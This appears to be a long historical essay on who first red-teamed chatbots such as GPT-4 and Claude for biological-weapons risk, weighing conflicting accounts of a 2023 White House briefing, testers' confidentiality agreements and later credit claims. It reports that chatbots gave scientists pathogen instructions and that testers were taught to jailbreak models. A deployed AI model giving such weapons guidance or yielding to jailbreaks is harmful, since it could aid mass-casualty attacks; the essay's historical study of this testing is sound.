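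Credit for the demonstration still depends on which chatbot was used. If the contents of the tubes came from Claude's answers, the demonstration grew out of a project Anthropic had commissioned. If they came from ChatGPT's, it grew out of an outsider's test of a public product, which OpenAI had no part in arranging.

Only Bloomberg's podcast takes a position on whose idea the box was. It presents the box as Casagrande's response to his team's results and reports that he called it a stunt. The New York Times did not credit Esvelt with the idea, and the phrase "helped craft" implies that at least one other person was involved. Esvelt had been warning lawmakers about synthetic biology for years and could have suggested a prop, but neither account claims that he did.

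The New York Times reports that Esvelt packed the box that reached the White House, while Bloomberg reports that Casagrande assembled it. The accounts would still conflict if Esvelt had posted the filled tubes to Casagrande in another box and Casagrande had moved them into the black one, because both describe the box that reached the White House. At least one account is wrong or incomplete. A courier's receipt or an email between the two men might settle the question, but until one appears the entry should be "unknown".

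The accounts agree that Esvelt obtained the DNA, and that claim deserves more confidence. They differ on much else, so one reporter is unlikely to have copied the other. Bloomberg also had no evident reason to exaggerate Esvelt's role, since its story was about Casagrande.

### What each informant could know

Bloomberg reporter Riley Griffin first heard about the box from government officials who had been at the briefing, and she talked to several attendees. They could tell her who carried the box and how the room reacted, but none of them had watched anyone fill the tubes or question a chatbot. They learned about those steps from Casagrande's presentation, so their accounts of them count as one source. Griffin also spoke to one of Anthropic's founders, who could have known what Claude had told Gryphon's team.

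The New York Times did not attribute its paragraph about the box to anyone. Esvelt is the likely informant, because he had shared transcripts with the newspaper and spoken to its reporter, and he would know the details about the tubes best. In each account, the likely informant does the hands-on work of preparing the box. That need not mean that either man was dishonest, because people remember their own part in a joint effort better than anyone else's.

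Both men also had interests that could have shaped their accounts. Casagrande was describing work for a client, and his account, in which Anthropic let its contractor speak freely to officials, makes the client look responsible. But it also makes Claude the source of dangerous advice, which a contractor eager to please would have had reason to play down. Esvelt wants companies to restrict more biological information. The paper on the MIT exercise called for screening orders for synthetic DNA, and it lists him as a member of the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on such screening. A demonstration that used purchased DNA supported that cause.

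Bloomberg published its account sixteen months after the briefing and The New York Times about three years after, so Bloomberg's is less likely to suffer from faded memories. But Bloomberg also made mistakes about timing. In its podcast, Casagrande's team tests Claude for more than 150 hours, and the results frighten him into preparing the box. Anthropic counted those hours over the six months to late July 2023. The briefing was in April, when the work was at most three months old, so Casagrande probably briefed officials on early findings, with much of the testing still to come.

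Around the time of the New York Times article, the newspaper's reporters got ChatGPT to discuss the virus from the White House demonstration. Their test is evidence about ChatGPT's later safeguards, but it does not show which chatbot Esvelt had used in 2023, so it does not confirm the newspaper's version.

### Retellings

Later versions of the story add no new witnesses. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary that also appeared in *Time*, attributes the story to Casagrande and leaves out Esvelt. It opens with the same details as Bloomberg's article, in the same order: the small container, the dozen test tubes, the ingredients that could cause a pandemic "if properly assembled", and then the chatbot's recipe. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also begins with the black box and the dozen tubes. Either these writers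 worked from Bloomberg's article or Casagrande tells the story the same way each time, so the three accounts count as one source.

The other version has spread in the same way. Dance's paragraph from the New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* also appears on the website of MIT's Media Lab, where Esvelt works. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* states that Esvelt "had a colleague bring" the tubes to the meeting, whereas The New York Times had written only that a colleague brought them. The change makes Esvelt the organiser and Casagrande, if he was the colleague, a messenger, but Ynetnews had no evident source beyond the Times article.

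### The visitor logs and the date of Esvelt's questions

Bloomberg gives the most exact date for the briefing, April 2023. The New York Times wrote in April 2026 that the demonstration had taken place "nearly three years ago", which fits a slightly later date better. But a reporter writing a few weeks before publication could have used the same words for a meeting in late April 2023.

The White House visitor logs could show the date of the visit. The Biden administration published them monthly, and an entry usually lists the visitor, the time, the building and the person visited. An entry for Casagrande would confirm the month and might identify the official who received him. An entry for Esvelt on the same day would show that he attended, which neither account mentions. A missing entry would prove little, because the administration withheld records of some visits, including ones it considered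 sensitive for national security. The logs would not show who packed the box, and neither the Bloomberg podcast nor The New York Times cites them.

The briefing's date also helps to date Esvelt's own test. If he questioned ChatGPT for the demonstration, he did so after its release at the end of November 2022 and early enough before the briefing to obtain the DNA. That would put his test between about December 2022 and April 2023, a period that includes Gryphon's start in February.

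Bloomberg's version would make an early date for Esvelt's questions to ChatGPT unlikely. In it, Claude had already suggested the pathogen when Casagrande asked Esvelt to buy the DNA, so Gryphon had begun testing by then. Esvelt would have questioned ChatGPT after Gryphon began questioning Claude, unless he had already been asking it questions for his own reasons. The New York Times article doesn't describe any request from Casagrande, so December remains possible. Even if Esvelt began in December, OpenAI's experts may have started before him, since they probably began testing GPT-4 for biological risk in 2022.

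A dated transcript of the conversation would reduce this uncertainty considerably. The New York Times showed seven experts the transcripts that Esvelt and other scientists had shared, but the article does not mention a transcript of the 2023 exchange. It says ChatGPT's instructions were accurate, presumably based on Esvelt's judgement. He is well qualified to make it, but nobody else is known to have checked the instructions.

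### Who alerted the White House

If both accounts are broadly right, Casagrande gave the briefing and Esvelt supplied the DNA, so no single person alerted the government. Anthropic allowed a contractor to tell officials about its product's weaknesses three months before Amodei described the project to senators.

The officials already had some interest in the subject, since someone must have invited Casagrande or agreed to see him. Ekins had briefed the White House on AI and chemical weapons the year before, and Matheny had raised AI and bioterrorism in the Senate in March 2023. OpenAI's system card, which included findings on biological weapons, had been public for at least two weeks by the start of April. Even so, Casagrande's is the earliest White House briefing on chatbots and biological weapons that these sources report.

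Griffin said her reporting suggested that the "initial briefings" began a massive government effort to think about biological risk in a new way. She had good sources for how people at the briefing reacted, but she heard of it because it had impressed the people who told her about it. Officials who were unimpressed, or who had already taken up the subject for other reasons, had less cause to mention it to a journalist.

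The podcast moves straight from the box of test tubes to Biden's executive order, "just a few months after". According to Sandbrink, the order required federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen DNA orders, an issue the test tubes illustrated. Soice and colleagues noted that specialists had known since 2006 that such screening was important. The box may have helped advance an old proposal, but the timing cannot show that it did.

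The blogger Chemjobber questioned whether officials should have been impressed, writing that it was easy to fool non-scientists and that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. Chemjobber also suspected that university libraries were a better source for a would-be attacker than ChatGPT. The steak comparison undersells the demonstration, since somebody had chosen this DNA because it belonged to a dangerous pathogen. But Bloomberg reported that the material was not infectious without technical laboratory work. The buyer was also a genetic engineer at MIT, the sort of customer a careful supplier would expect to serve, so his success is weak evidence about whether a novice could do the same.

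None of this shows who began the testing. Casagrande's presentation that April drew on tests people had already done by questioning chatbots. The closed briefing reached only a few officials, and the box became widely known only when Bloomberg reported it in August 2024. Influencing the government required access to officials and freedom to speak, so someone who questioned GPT-4 about pathogens for OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, under a confidentiality agreement, could have been the first tester without alerting anyone.

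## What confidentiality hides, and which records could still be opened

Many of the facts missing from this dispute probably still exist in private records. OpenAI presumably knows when its biorisk testers first questioned GPT-4, and Anthropic should know who first contacted Gryphon Scientific. Such facts may be kept private because they are dangerous to publish, because a contract forbids disclosure, because a business wants to protect its dealings, or because officials met in private. Each reason applies to different facts and stops applying at a different point.

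### Four reasons for silence

Shoker's remark about informing good-faith readers but not bad actors is an argument about information hazards. It explains the questions and answers missing from the GPT-4 system card, but not the missing dates.

The testers who would not describe the weapons tests to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists may have shared Shoker's concern, or they may have signed agreements that forbade them to discuss the tests. The magazine did not report which. The difference matters because a nondisclosure agreement, depending on its wording, can cover when a tester started and who recruited them as well as dangerous answers.

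Commercial secrecy mostly hides names. In October 2023 Gryphon's chief scientific officer, Margaret Rush, presented the firm to IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Her slides (Rush 2023, *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk*) described the firm's work on the misuse of language models for biological threats and listed its clients only as "Leading LLM developers; USG; G7 government" (USG is the US government). Another slide, about vaccine misinformation, named the client as the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, so Gryphon had no general rule against naming clients. Rush also had a reason to name famous clients, since she was advertising the firm to possible partners. Most likely, the AI companies or the governments wanted to stay anonymous, or Gryphon assumed they did.

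Rush put the number of developers at three. Six weeks later, Casagrande named Anthropic in his statement to senators, but not the other two. He was summarising "what can be shared publicly" and did not explain who had set that limit. It could have come from Anthropic, a government client or his own judgement of the hazard. He still disclosed the month the work began and that Anthropic had approached Gryphon.

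When government meetings are closed, the public can't see who asked for them, who attended or when they took place. The clearest case is Casagrande's White House briefing, which the public learned about from a journalist sixteen months later. Amodei told senators that Anthropic had also briefed US officials, but he didn't say which ones or when. A closed meeting can still leave a public record. Schumer's forum met in private, but his office published the participants' written statements, including Casagrande's.

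### Does the hazard extend to names and dates?

The information hazard is the most respectable of the four reasons, and someone could use it to defend keeping the history of the tests secret too. The argument would run as follows:

1. The results of biological red-teaming are dangerous.
2. Dates and names reveal the results.
3. Therefore developers must withhold dates and names.

This is a reconstruction. Shoker and Anthropic explained why they held back findings, and neither claimed that a start date was dangerous.

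The first step is true of exact questions and answers, but not of everything a tester learns, since OpenAI and Casagrande each published a summary of their results. The second step is much weaker. If OpenAI announced that a biologist had first questioned GPT-4 on 14 November 2022, an attacker would learn that somebody had questioned an unfinished model that was never available to the public. The announcement would not include any of the questions or answers, or show whether the answers were any good.

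Names reveal little more. When the Financial Times named 14 testers, any danger came from White's account of his nerve-agent test. Without it, readers would have learned only that a computational chemist had tested the model. Similarly, for biology, Casagrande's statement gives names and a start month. He limited that summary to what he could share publicly, so he could hardly have included those details if they gave away the results.

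OpenAI's own staff have made a similar distinction between what to withhold and what to disclose. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, warned that red-teaming can create information hazards, for example by exposing a little-known jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) or another technique for producing harmful content. They also listed what a developer might choose to disclose, including which versions people tested and when, the categories of testing, and the testers' backgrounds and areas of focus. With that information about GPT-4's biological testing, a historian could probably tell whether it began before Gryphon's work.

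The best reason to withhold names is that an expert's speciality can hint at what was tested. If a company named a scientist who had spent a career on one toxin, readers could guess the subject of many of the questions. People can also combine harmless facts to infer sensitive ones. Two matching descriptions of a method were enough to show that OpenAI's unnamed chemistry tester was very probably White, and an attacker could use the same technique to do harm. One of the misuses identified in Gryphon's workshops was using a language model to reconstruct the redacted parts of a sensitive scientific document.

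Even so, an evaluator's name is a weak hint. An attacker would learn from it that a company thought a subject worth testing, which is often obvious, but not what the model answered. The hint also exists only when the evaluator specializes in a narrow field. The name of a firm like Gryphon, which worked on biosecurity in general, reveals almost nothing.

Another reason for confidentiality is the testers' safety. Someone known to have spent weeks drawing dangerous answers out of a model might be harassed, or targeted by a foreign intelligence service that wants their notes. This is a good reason to let testers stay anonymous, whether or not their names would reveal results, but it doesn't justify withholding the month they started, how many there were or whether the company approached them.

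Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking testers for conflicts of interest. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged that testers often have research interests or other stakes, and that early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage. Organisations can also use hazard as a convenient excuse for secrecy. Burden, the Cambridge researcher, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that internal testing can put organisations under pressure to "shove things under the rug". There is no evidence that OpenAI left out its dates for that reason, but it could easily remove the suspicion. A sentence such as "a virologist whom we recruited in October 2022 began testing in November" would go a long way towards settling the order of events without naming anyone.

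### What OpenAI's testers agreed to

OpenAI has not published the agreements that its GPT-4 testers signed in 2022, but the testers' behaviour gives some indication of the terms. Kahn, White and others discussed their work under their own names within weeks of the launch, and the Financial Times learned their hours and pay. If they had signed non-disclosure agreements, these either allowed such interviews or stopped covering much of the work once GPT-4 was public.

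The terms for later testers are better documented. In September 2023 OpenAI invited specialists, including biologists and chemists, to join a standing Red Teaming Network. OpenAI (2023) promised to pay members for project work but warned that projects were often subject to non-disclosure agreements or might "remain confidential for an indefinite period". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that members would remain anonymous. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include that condition, and the company thanked 25 outside testers of GPT-4V by name that same month.

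Two years later, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside organisations that assess its models before release. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it said that all these assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish. Three of the contract terms would matter a lot if the biorisk testers of 2022 had signed something similar.

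First, the agreement itself is confidential. A tester bound by this clause could not show a journalist the contract, even if the journalist only wanted its date. The confidentiality terms also cover the outputs of OpenAI's unreleased models, including "versions and snapshots". Much of the testing in 2022 used early versions of GPT-4 that never became public, so their answers could stay confidential long after GPT-4's launch.

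The remaining term is more helpful to historians. In one extract, the duty of confidentiality lapses two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. Under such a clause, a tester whom OpenAI contacted in September 2022 could have described that contact from September 2024, unless the company regarded it as a trade secret, which would be hard to justify. But the extracts seem to come from at least two kinds of agreement, since one refers to a "Supplier" and another to a "Researcher". The supplier's terms, as published, have no two-year limit. A biologist who tested GPT-4 would have to reread their own contract to know whether the limit applied to them.

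Less is known about Anthropic's terms. According to Bloomberg, the company let Casagrande brief the government freely, so either his firm's agreement allowed such briefings or Anthropic waived the restrictions for them.

### The dispute of 2024

In May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign unusually strict agreements, one of which she had seen. She wrote, in a passage that the software developer Willison reproduced on his blog, that it barred former staff from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose equity worth millions of dollars.

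OpenAI backed down within days. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised.

Over the summer, whistleblowers filed a complaint asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted workers from speaking out about the risks of its technology (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). In a letter to Altman on 1 August, the US senator Charles Grassley (2024) worried that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements might be stopping employees from talking to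 regulators.

These changes help only a little in reconstructing the history of biological testing. OpenAI released former employees from their promises not to disparage the company, but not from their promises to keep its information confidential. An ex-employee can now say the weapons testing was inadequate without risking their shares, but still may not be free to publish the email in which somebody first suggested testing for biological risks. The company also sent its message to former employees, not to the outside experts who did much of the testing.

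OpenAI (2026) later extended its policy on raising concerns. The January 2026 version covers "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", which should include paid testers, and promises not to retaliate against people who report concerns in good faith to regulators, law enforcement or Congress. But the policy protects reports of misconduct and of risks from AI, and an account of who proposed a test in 2022 is neither. It also treats leaks to the media as misconduct. In the post announcing the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) added that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A congressional committee could probably learn about the origins of the testing from a willing witness, but a historian would have to ask OpenAI.

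### The records that could settle it

The following records probably exist, or did once. The holders are inferences from how companies and governments usually work.

| Record | Probable holder | What it could show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices of GPT-4's biorisk testers | OpenAI; the testers | When OpenAI commissioned the work, and who did it | Contract terms may themselves be confidential |
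| Model access logs and testers' written findings | OpenAI | The day of the first biological question | The contents are hazardous, though the dates are not |
| OpenAI's planning documents and emails from 2022 | OpenAI | Who proposed including biology | Commercial secrecy |
| First emails and contract between Anthropic and Gryphon | Anthropic; Deloitte or whoever kept Gryphon's files | Who made the approach, and when | Client confidentiality |
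| The order for the DNA in the test tubes | Esvelt; the supplier | A latest date for choosing the pathogen | Customer confidentiality |
| Gryphon's federal contracts | The agencies that paid | Whether the government paid for early tests | Exemptions for commercial and classified information |
| Papers from the White House briefing | The National Archives or a White House office | Who invited Casagrande, and on what date | A waiting period for presidential records |

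The access logs are the most promising records for dates. Ahmad and colleagues described how OpenAI gives outside testers access through its programming interface, a product like ChatGPT or a special platform for collecting feedback. OpenAI also has them write up their findings, usually in a set format that may include each question, the model's answer, the subject and a rating of the risk. This describes practice in 2024, but the paper also reports that OpenAI used data from GPT-4's testers to build later evaluations, so it must have kept at least some of their questions. An employee could search such data for the earliest entry about biology and publish only the date.

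Logs may have gaps. OpenAI said in its 2025 post that it sometimes gives outside assessors "zero-data retention", meaning it does not store what they type. If it did so for a biorisk tester in 2022, the only record of the questions might be the tester's own notes.

The planning documents matter most for establishing whose idea the tests were. According to Ahmad and colleagues, internal teams generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, because they know what a model is expected to do and have seen early results. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. If OpenAI worked this way in 2022, a proposal to test biology should appear in an internal document from before recruitment began or soon after. Ahmad ran the testing programme for GPT-4, so she was in a position to know. But she and her colleagues were describing a general method two years later, and an internal team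 can act on an outside suggestion. They also mentioned that OpenAI had made preliminary risk assessments of GPT-3 and Codex. If either assessment covered biology, OpenAI's interest in the subject would predate GPT-4.

Gryphon's files are harder to trace. The terms of the firm's sale to Deloitte would determine whether Deloitte acquired its old client correspondence, and Casagrande may have kept his own copies. Whoever holds the files would normally still owe Anthropic confidentiality after the sale, so the simplest route is for Anthropic to release its half of the correspondence. Companies routinely delete old email, and a message from January 2023 may not last much longer.

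### Government files

Rush's slide shows that the US government was one of Gryphon's clients for this work by October 2023. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government publishes basic data on most of its contracts, such as the agency, amount and date. A contract on language models from early 2023 would show that officials were paying for such work earlier than any public account suggests, but not who started Anthropic's project. Rush's slide does not name the agency, so a requester would have to guess which one to ask, and agencies can withhold classified material and confidential business information.

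White House papers follow different rules, depending on who received Casagrande. National Security Council staff, who advise the president on security, create presidential records, which the public cannot request until five years after a president leaves office under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. Biden left in January 2025, so requests can begin in January 2030. A president may also restrict some categories, including classified information and confidential commercial information, for up to twelve years, until January 2037 for Biden's records. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, also part of the White House, is subject to the Freedom of Information Act without that delay. Both offices have used the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, so the visitor logs might be worth checking first for the name of Casagrande's host, which would show which rules apply.

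### Court filings

A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that no journalist could obtain, and OpenAI's contracts with its assessors allow court-ordered disclosures. The largest case so far is *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued in 2024, accusing the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), the trial opened in April 2026 in federal court in Oakland, California. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified.

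The evidence did touch on GPT-4's safety. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) covers the testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former employee who wanted safety processes the company would reliably follow. It also mentions GPT-4's deployment in India, one of the reasons the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. That episode concerned the model's release, not who tested it for biological risk.

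It is still unclear whether any exhibit concerns the testers. The Verge (2026) listed the exhibits as they became public, including a June 2015 email exchange, released on 29 April, in which Altman proposed an AI laboratory to Musk. Much of the dispute was about promises made when OpenAI was founded, which have little to do with the recruitment of a biologist in 2022. But OpenAI had a motive to show that it tested GPT-4 carefully, and Musk's lawyers had a motive to look for gaps in the testing.

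Messages to and from the board in late 2022 are the most likely to contain a mention. Labenz was in contact with board members that year about his testing of GPT-4, and lawyers in the case questioned two former members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, under oath. A board member who asked what the outside testers were finding might have received a dated reply listing the subjects tested.

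## How later accounts claim and assign credit

Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have described their early testing again in letters to governments, policy papers, system cards and interviews. These accounts can add facts that seemed unimportant at first, but they can also change the story in the teller's favour, sometimes unintentionally.

### Credit-claiming and what resembles it

Credit-claiming is a term from political science. In *Congress* (1974), a book on how the wish for re-election shapes what American legislators do, Mayhew defined it as acting so that people believe you personally caused the government to do something they want. Voters who believe this have a reason to re-elect the legislator. For AI companies and biosecurity specialists, it means presenting themselves or their organisations as the cause of a development now seen as valuable, to an audience that includes officials,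 journalists, investors and possible employees.

Mayhew was interested in when people believe a credit claim, whether or not it is true. A legislator who takes credit for a local dam may get it, even without having had anything to do with the dam, because voters expect legislators to bring home projects of that size. Hardly anyone believes a legislator who claims to have curbed inflation, since hundreds of others were involved and voters cannot easily find out who did what. "We began AI biosecurity testing" is like the inflation claim, while "we hired this firm in February" is closer to the dam claim. People find a specific claim easier to believe and easier to check, but as the dam example shows, it may still be false.

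*Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) compared social media posts and newsletters by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022 with measures of what the members had achieved. Those who claimed the most credit were also the most effective, although the researchers had expected the claims to be unreliable. In their theory, false claims are risky because the person who did the work, a political opponent or the press may expose them. That risk is lower in biological testing, where the person who did the work may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The study measured how often legislators claimed credit, not whether each claim was accurate, so it leaves open that a company with a good record could exaggerate its part in one event.

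Exaggerated claims of credit are easy to confuse with other errors. The Larkfield case can illustrate these errors. The microbiologist Osei proposed a test, and the company's head of safety, Brandt, approved it.

| Error | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated credit-claiming | Brandt tells a conference that the test was his idea | Osei's email |
| Honest misremembering | Osei recalls sending her email in November, not January | The date on the email |
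| Hindsight bias | Brandt recalls being sure from the start that the chatbot was dangerous | Notes in which he called the risk remote |
| Preference for one protagonist | A journalist tells the story through the consultancy's founder and leaves out Osei | The journalist's other interviews |

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to believe, once they know how something turned out, that they expected it all along. People who do this are usually sincere, and the bias affects what they remember thinking more than what they remember doing. Ordinary memory errors should go in both directions, so Osei would be as likely to date her email too late as too early. If someone's errors all make them look earlier or more important, credit-claiming or hindsight bias is a better explanation.

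When an account centers on one person, that is usually the journalist's choice. The Financial Times interviewed more than a dozen testers of GPT-4 in 2023 but opened its article with one of them, Andrew White, and his nerve agent test. White did not claim to have been first at anything. Bloomberg told the story of the White House test tubes mainly through Casagrande, and The New York Times told it through Esvelt.

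### Several groups could have started separately

The sociologist Robert Merton studied discoveries that two or more scientists had made independently, which he called "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are looking at the problem. Scientists who are far apart respond to many of the same pressures. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 cases by 1922, and Merton noted that scholars had kept rediscovering the idea of multiples itself.

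Testing chatbots for biological risk fits this pattern well. By the winter of 2022–2023, chatbots could answer some technical questions, and the pandemic had made many people think about biological threats. Asking a biologist to question a chatbot also takes less insight than most scientific discoveries do, so more than one person very likely thought of it.

However, Merton's argument applies to people who work independently, and Anthropic and OpenAI may not have done so. Anthropic's project began before OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card in March 2023, so Anthropic cannot have got the idea from the card. But Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders had left OpenAI at the end of 2020. If they had discussed biological misuse there, those conversations could have led to both companies' tests. Nobody in this dispute has described such a conversation,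 but the two companies' decisions are still not a clear case of independent discovery.

Microsoft is another possible early tester. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published case studies of its members' testing in *What is Red Teaming?*. The paper reports that Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and had more than 20 of its own specialists test the model without any safeguards added by Microsoft. Microsoft also gave access to a small group of national security specialists and interviewed them about the risks. This work came before Microsoft tested Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4, which launched in February 2023. One of these specialists may therefore have asked GPT-4 about pathogens before Gryphon Scientific started work. However, Microsoft did not mention biology, so on present evidence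 its exercise does not count as a biological test. Microsoft also did not claim to have been first.

Merton made a more sweeping claim in 1961, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that seem to have a single author (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). This is hard to disprove, since one can always suppose that somebody else would soon have made the same discovery. Showing that several people began testing chatbots separately would still require evidence about each of them.

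He observed that few scientists stay calm when they learn that someone else has already made their discovery, and he suspected that this discomfort led scholars to neglect multiples. The same discomfort could lead someone to leave a rival out of an account of the first tests without intending to deceive.

### A test for retrospective claims

Four questions help in judging any later claim about who began the testing:

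1. **Who gains if people believe it?** A claim that costs the speaker something deserves more trust than one that benefits them.
2. **How specific is it?** Someone can check a month, a name or a contract, but not a phrase such as "a leader in the field".
3. **Does it match what the same party said at the time?** A claim that appears only after the work has become prestigious is suspect.
4. **Does anyone with opposed interests confirm it?** A competitor's agreement is worth more than a partner's.

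No single answer settles the matter. Self-interest alone is a poor reason to reject a claim, because people who really did begin something also gain by saying so. The third question is often the most useful because the earlier account was already written and can't be changed to fit the later one, although companies also had interests in 2023 that may have shaped what they wrote then.

### Anthropic's accounts from 2023 to 2026

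In its July 2023 post, Anthropic took credit for advocating the voluntary commitments on security testing that companies had made at the White House that month, but did not claim to be the first to test a chatbot for biological risk.

Anthropic described its safety policies in a letter to the UK government dated 5 October 2023, and published the contents in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). The answer on testing, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, describes the company as "a leading voice" for rigorous evaluations and red-teaming "in its short existence". This claim does badly on the first two questions, since Anthropic stood to gain from impressing a government that was forming its AI policy, and nobody can check who counts as a leading voice. It also goes further than the July post. But the claim is about advocacy, so it doesn't imply that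 Anthropic was the first to test anything.

In the same answer, Anthropic wrote that it had "contracted with a third party" to evaluate its model for misuses potentially relevant to national security. This is more useful evidence because it is specific, Anthropic gives some of the credit to an outsider, and it came two months before Casagrande named Gryphon as Anthropic's partner. It also shows that Anthropic commissioned outside work under contract, which the July post had left vague. The contractor could have been a different firm working on another subject, but biology was the only national security project that Anthropic had described by then. Anthropic named two other outside evaluators in the same answer, the Alignment Research Center and a Stanford benchmarking project, so it probably had a particular reason for not naming this one.

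The letter also helps to date Anthropic's description of the leader of its red-teaming as a former UK government official. The policy page containing that description was another of the answers to the British government, so that person was in charge by early October 2023. This does not establish who was in charge in January.

Anthropic's contribution to the Frontier Model Forum's case studies, also from October 2023, differs slightly from its July post. In July it wrote that the experts "learned to converse with, jailbreak, and assess" its model. In October it wrote, "We taught the experts how to jailbreak our models". Both can be accurate, but the second gives the company a larger role. Anthropic also changed its description of when the work took place, from "the past six months" to six months "in 2023", which, taken literally, excludes a start in late 2022.

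That wording matters because, in the same document, OpenAI repeated that it had begun recruiting GPT-4 testers in August 2022 and that biorisk was among their fields. Anthropic dated its own project to 2023 and did not claim any earlier work. This is the closest thing to confirmation from a competitor, but it is indirect, since Anthropic did not comment on OpenAI's dates and probably could not check when OpenAI's biorisk specialists had started.

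In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, a March 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that it had "spearheaded a first-of-its-kind partnership" with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency that was evaluating Claude's knowledge of nuclear and radiological risks in a classified environment. Anthropic also described its newer biological evaluations at length but did not claim a first in biology. Perhaps it did not believe it had been first, but the post covered only the previous year's work, so the origins of the biology project may have been out of scope.

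Anthropic's September 2025 essay *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* also leaves out the 2023 project. It refers to research from that year only once, in a footnote about an experiment that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with language models and plans written with only the internet. That was probably RAND's experiment, which Gryphon had helped to run. Anthropic also pointed out that every safety framework published by a leading AI developer mentions biological risk, which presents the subject as an industry-wide concern. The essay was a reply to sceptics, and an account of who tested first would not have answered them, so the omission is weak evidence of how the company views its own role.

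By 2026, Anthropic was using its testing to defend its reputation. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September the company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity when responding to a departing researcher, who had accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic was considering a public share sale at the time. Because the testing now helps the company's reputation, any new claim it makes about how the testing began deserves closer scrutiny than one from 2023.

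### OpenAI's accounts from 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's histories of its testing usually begin with DALL·E 2, an image generator. In *Red Teaming Network* (September 2023), OpenAI wrote that it had started with internal testing and moved on to outside experts, and gave DALL·E 2 and GPT-4 as examples. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) dates the outside testing of DALL·E 2 to early 2022. A summary of a talk by Lama Ahmad, which OpenAI published on its forum, presents the history alongside the company's product launches.

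These accounts are consistent and specific, and they contain no claim to have done biological testing first. But they could easily mislead a reader looking for such a claim. "OpenAI has used outside experts since early 2022" does not mean that it has tested for biological risk since then, because the first of those experts worked on DALL·E 2, which cannot answer questions. A reader who missed this would date OpenAI's biological testing to about six months before the company began recruiting experts for GPT-4.

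OpenAI's description of its priorities has changed more. Ahmad and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that for GPT-4 the company had prioritised fields such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous capabilities and power-seeking behaviour. The system card of March 2023 listed 13 fields without ranking them, starting with fairness. The later list closely resembles the dangers OpenAI was formally tracking by 2024, including biological threats, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, so hindsight may have influenced how the company described its 2022 priorities. But the technical report of March 2023 had already singled out several of the same subjects. The later account is therefore consistent with what OpenAI said when it released GPT-4, but it is not good evidence of what mattered most when recruitment began in August 2022.

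Ahmad and colleagues also wrote that US government guidelines for red-teaming would draw in part on methods developed by "labs like OpenAI". OpenAI gains if officials adopt methods it already uses, but the wording shares the credit with other companies, and the government agency preparing the guidelines could have objected if the statement was wrong. OpenAI was similarly restrained about biology. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, its study of whether GPT-4 helped people more than existing resources did, refers to existing research on AI and biological threats. In the August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that its testing built on work described in the GPT-4 card, and it likewise did not claim to have been first.

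Figures can change between accounts even when nobody is trying to claim credit, as the number of GPT-4 testers did. In March 2023 OpenAI wrote that it had engaged more than 50 experts for GPT-4, and it thanked 41 people by name. The Frontier Model Forum's document gives the number recruited as 41, perhaps because somebody counted the names. OpenAI reported more than 100 testers for GPT-4o, a different model. VentureBeat then reported that more than 100 outside testers had worked on GPT-4 before its launch, probably because it confused the two models' names. Its figure makes OpenAI's 2022 effort look at least twice as large as the Forum's does.

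### Former colleagues and books

In an essay of June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI's possible future ability to produce biological weapons had been "clear to Anthropic" in 2023–2024. Hindsight bias most affects claims like this one, about what people believed. His Senate testimony supports the claim by showing that Anthropic held a similar view by the middle of 2023, but he gave it after nearly six months of testing. Anthropic had described the purpose of the project as finding a baseline of risk, which suggests that the danger was less clear when the work began.

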